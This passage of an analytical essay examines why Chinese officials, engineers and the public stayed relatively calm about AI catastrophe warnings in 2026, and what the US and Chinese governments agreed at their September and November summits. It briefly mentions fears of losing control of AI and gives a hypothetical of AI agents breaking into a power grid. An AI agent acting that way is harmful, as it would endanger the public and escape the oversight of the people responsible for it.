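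Huxiu acknowledges that this quiet has a drawback. Chinese companies follow many rules, but outsiders can hardly check what they do in practice. Few employees resign and publish their reasons as Coxon did, and technical teams rarely tell the public what harm their own models could cause. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, according to Lee. This system could keep people calm by handling risks well or by keeping bad news inside the companies, and an observer can't tell which from the number of registrations.

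**Weaker models.** Li Yong (李勇), a financial researcher interviewed by Huxiu, gave roughly the same reason as Xu of Huawei. He said China was still catching up and focused mostly on using AI in industry, so regulators prioritized problems they could already see, such as illegal content and leaked data. Lee adds that a developer has more to fear from a politically sensitive answer, which can ruin its business immediately, than from a catastrophe years away.

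The gap between Chinese and American models probably best explains how Chinese engineers spend their time. It is a weaker reason for calm, because a dangerous American model could harm people in China too. If the gap does explain the calm, alarm should grow as it closes. The stronger wording in Qiushi fits this, but the Hugging Face incident explains it equally well.

The authorities did not keep talk of catastrophe from Chinese readers. The Global Times itself reported the American warnings, and the state-run Guangming Online carried its report on 10 September (translated in Cowhig, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026). The same day, 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) retold an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist at length and said that people might well be losing their understanding and control of AI.

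On 11 September Huxiu republished an essay that compared humanity's future to the fate of Native Americans after the Europeans came. The writer anticipated the charge of fear marketing and conceded that Silicon Valley had a motive to present itself as the only guardian of a dangerous technology. But the writer argued that the alarm now came from people who build the models, people responsible for making them safe, and one who had quit, so readers might reject their percentages but could no longer dismiss the threat as outsiders' science fiction.

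Censorship may still limit whom people can accuse. Much of this coverage concerned American companies, whose failures are safe to discuss. An entrepreneur who spoke to Lin asked to remain anonymous because the subject was sensitive. A Chinese counterpart to Coxon would have to accuse a national champion, and perhaps the officials who approved its products. The scarcity of Chinese whistleblowers is therefore weak evidence of what employees believe.

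The suspicion that Amodei wanted to hold China back explains the September reaction well. Officials and newspapers that attacked him had accepted similar warnings from Xi, Zeng and others, so they were objecting mainly to the speaker and his terms. Su said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a capability on which its sovereignty depends. But distrust of the speaker can't be the whole explanation, because Zeng's warning caused no comparable alarm either, even though he is Chinese and made his case in People's Daily.

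Distrust best explains the officials' hostility to Amodei, and the effort to catch up best explains the engineers' priorities. Public calm probably comes more from optimism and the lack of open conflict over AI, although Lin's and Kuo's reporting doesn't show how much each contributes. These explanations could all be true even if Chinese people haven't examined the dangers and concluded that they are unreal.

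### What the two governments agreed

Xi visited Washington for three days in late September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. Before the talks, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same way. Xi called for joint action against the misuse of AI and for keeping it under human control.

According to Lee, the White House then announced that the governments had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for AI in general. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the term.

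A channel for reporting AI incidents could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington could quickly tell Beijing it had not ordered an attack. But governments can only share what they know, so companies would have to report failures to them promptly, and outsiders can rarely tell whether Chinese companies do.

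Days after the summit, Trump made clear that he had conceded little. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not combine efforts with China because "we're leading by a lot". ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes his claim that people who want brakes are trying to stop American progress. The Global Times had similarly accused Amodei of trying to stop Chinese progress. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026), analysts feared that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

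Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, three days after the date of Qiushi's warning. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails", without giving details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. That would extend a promise Xi and Joe Biden made in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, and Voice of America reported that the military agreement appeared in no written statement.

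Neither government agreed to slow down in September or November. Trump refused because he thought America was ahead. Many Chinese engineers thought China was behind, so they prioritized catching up.
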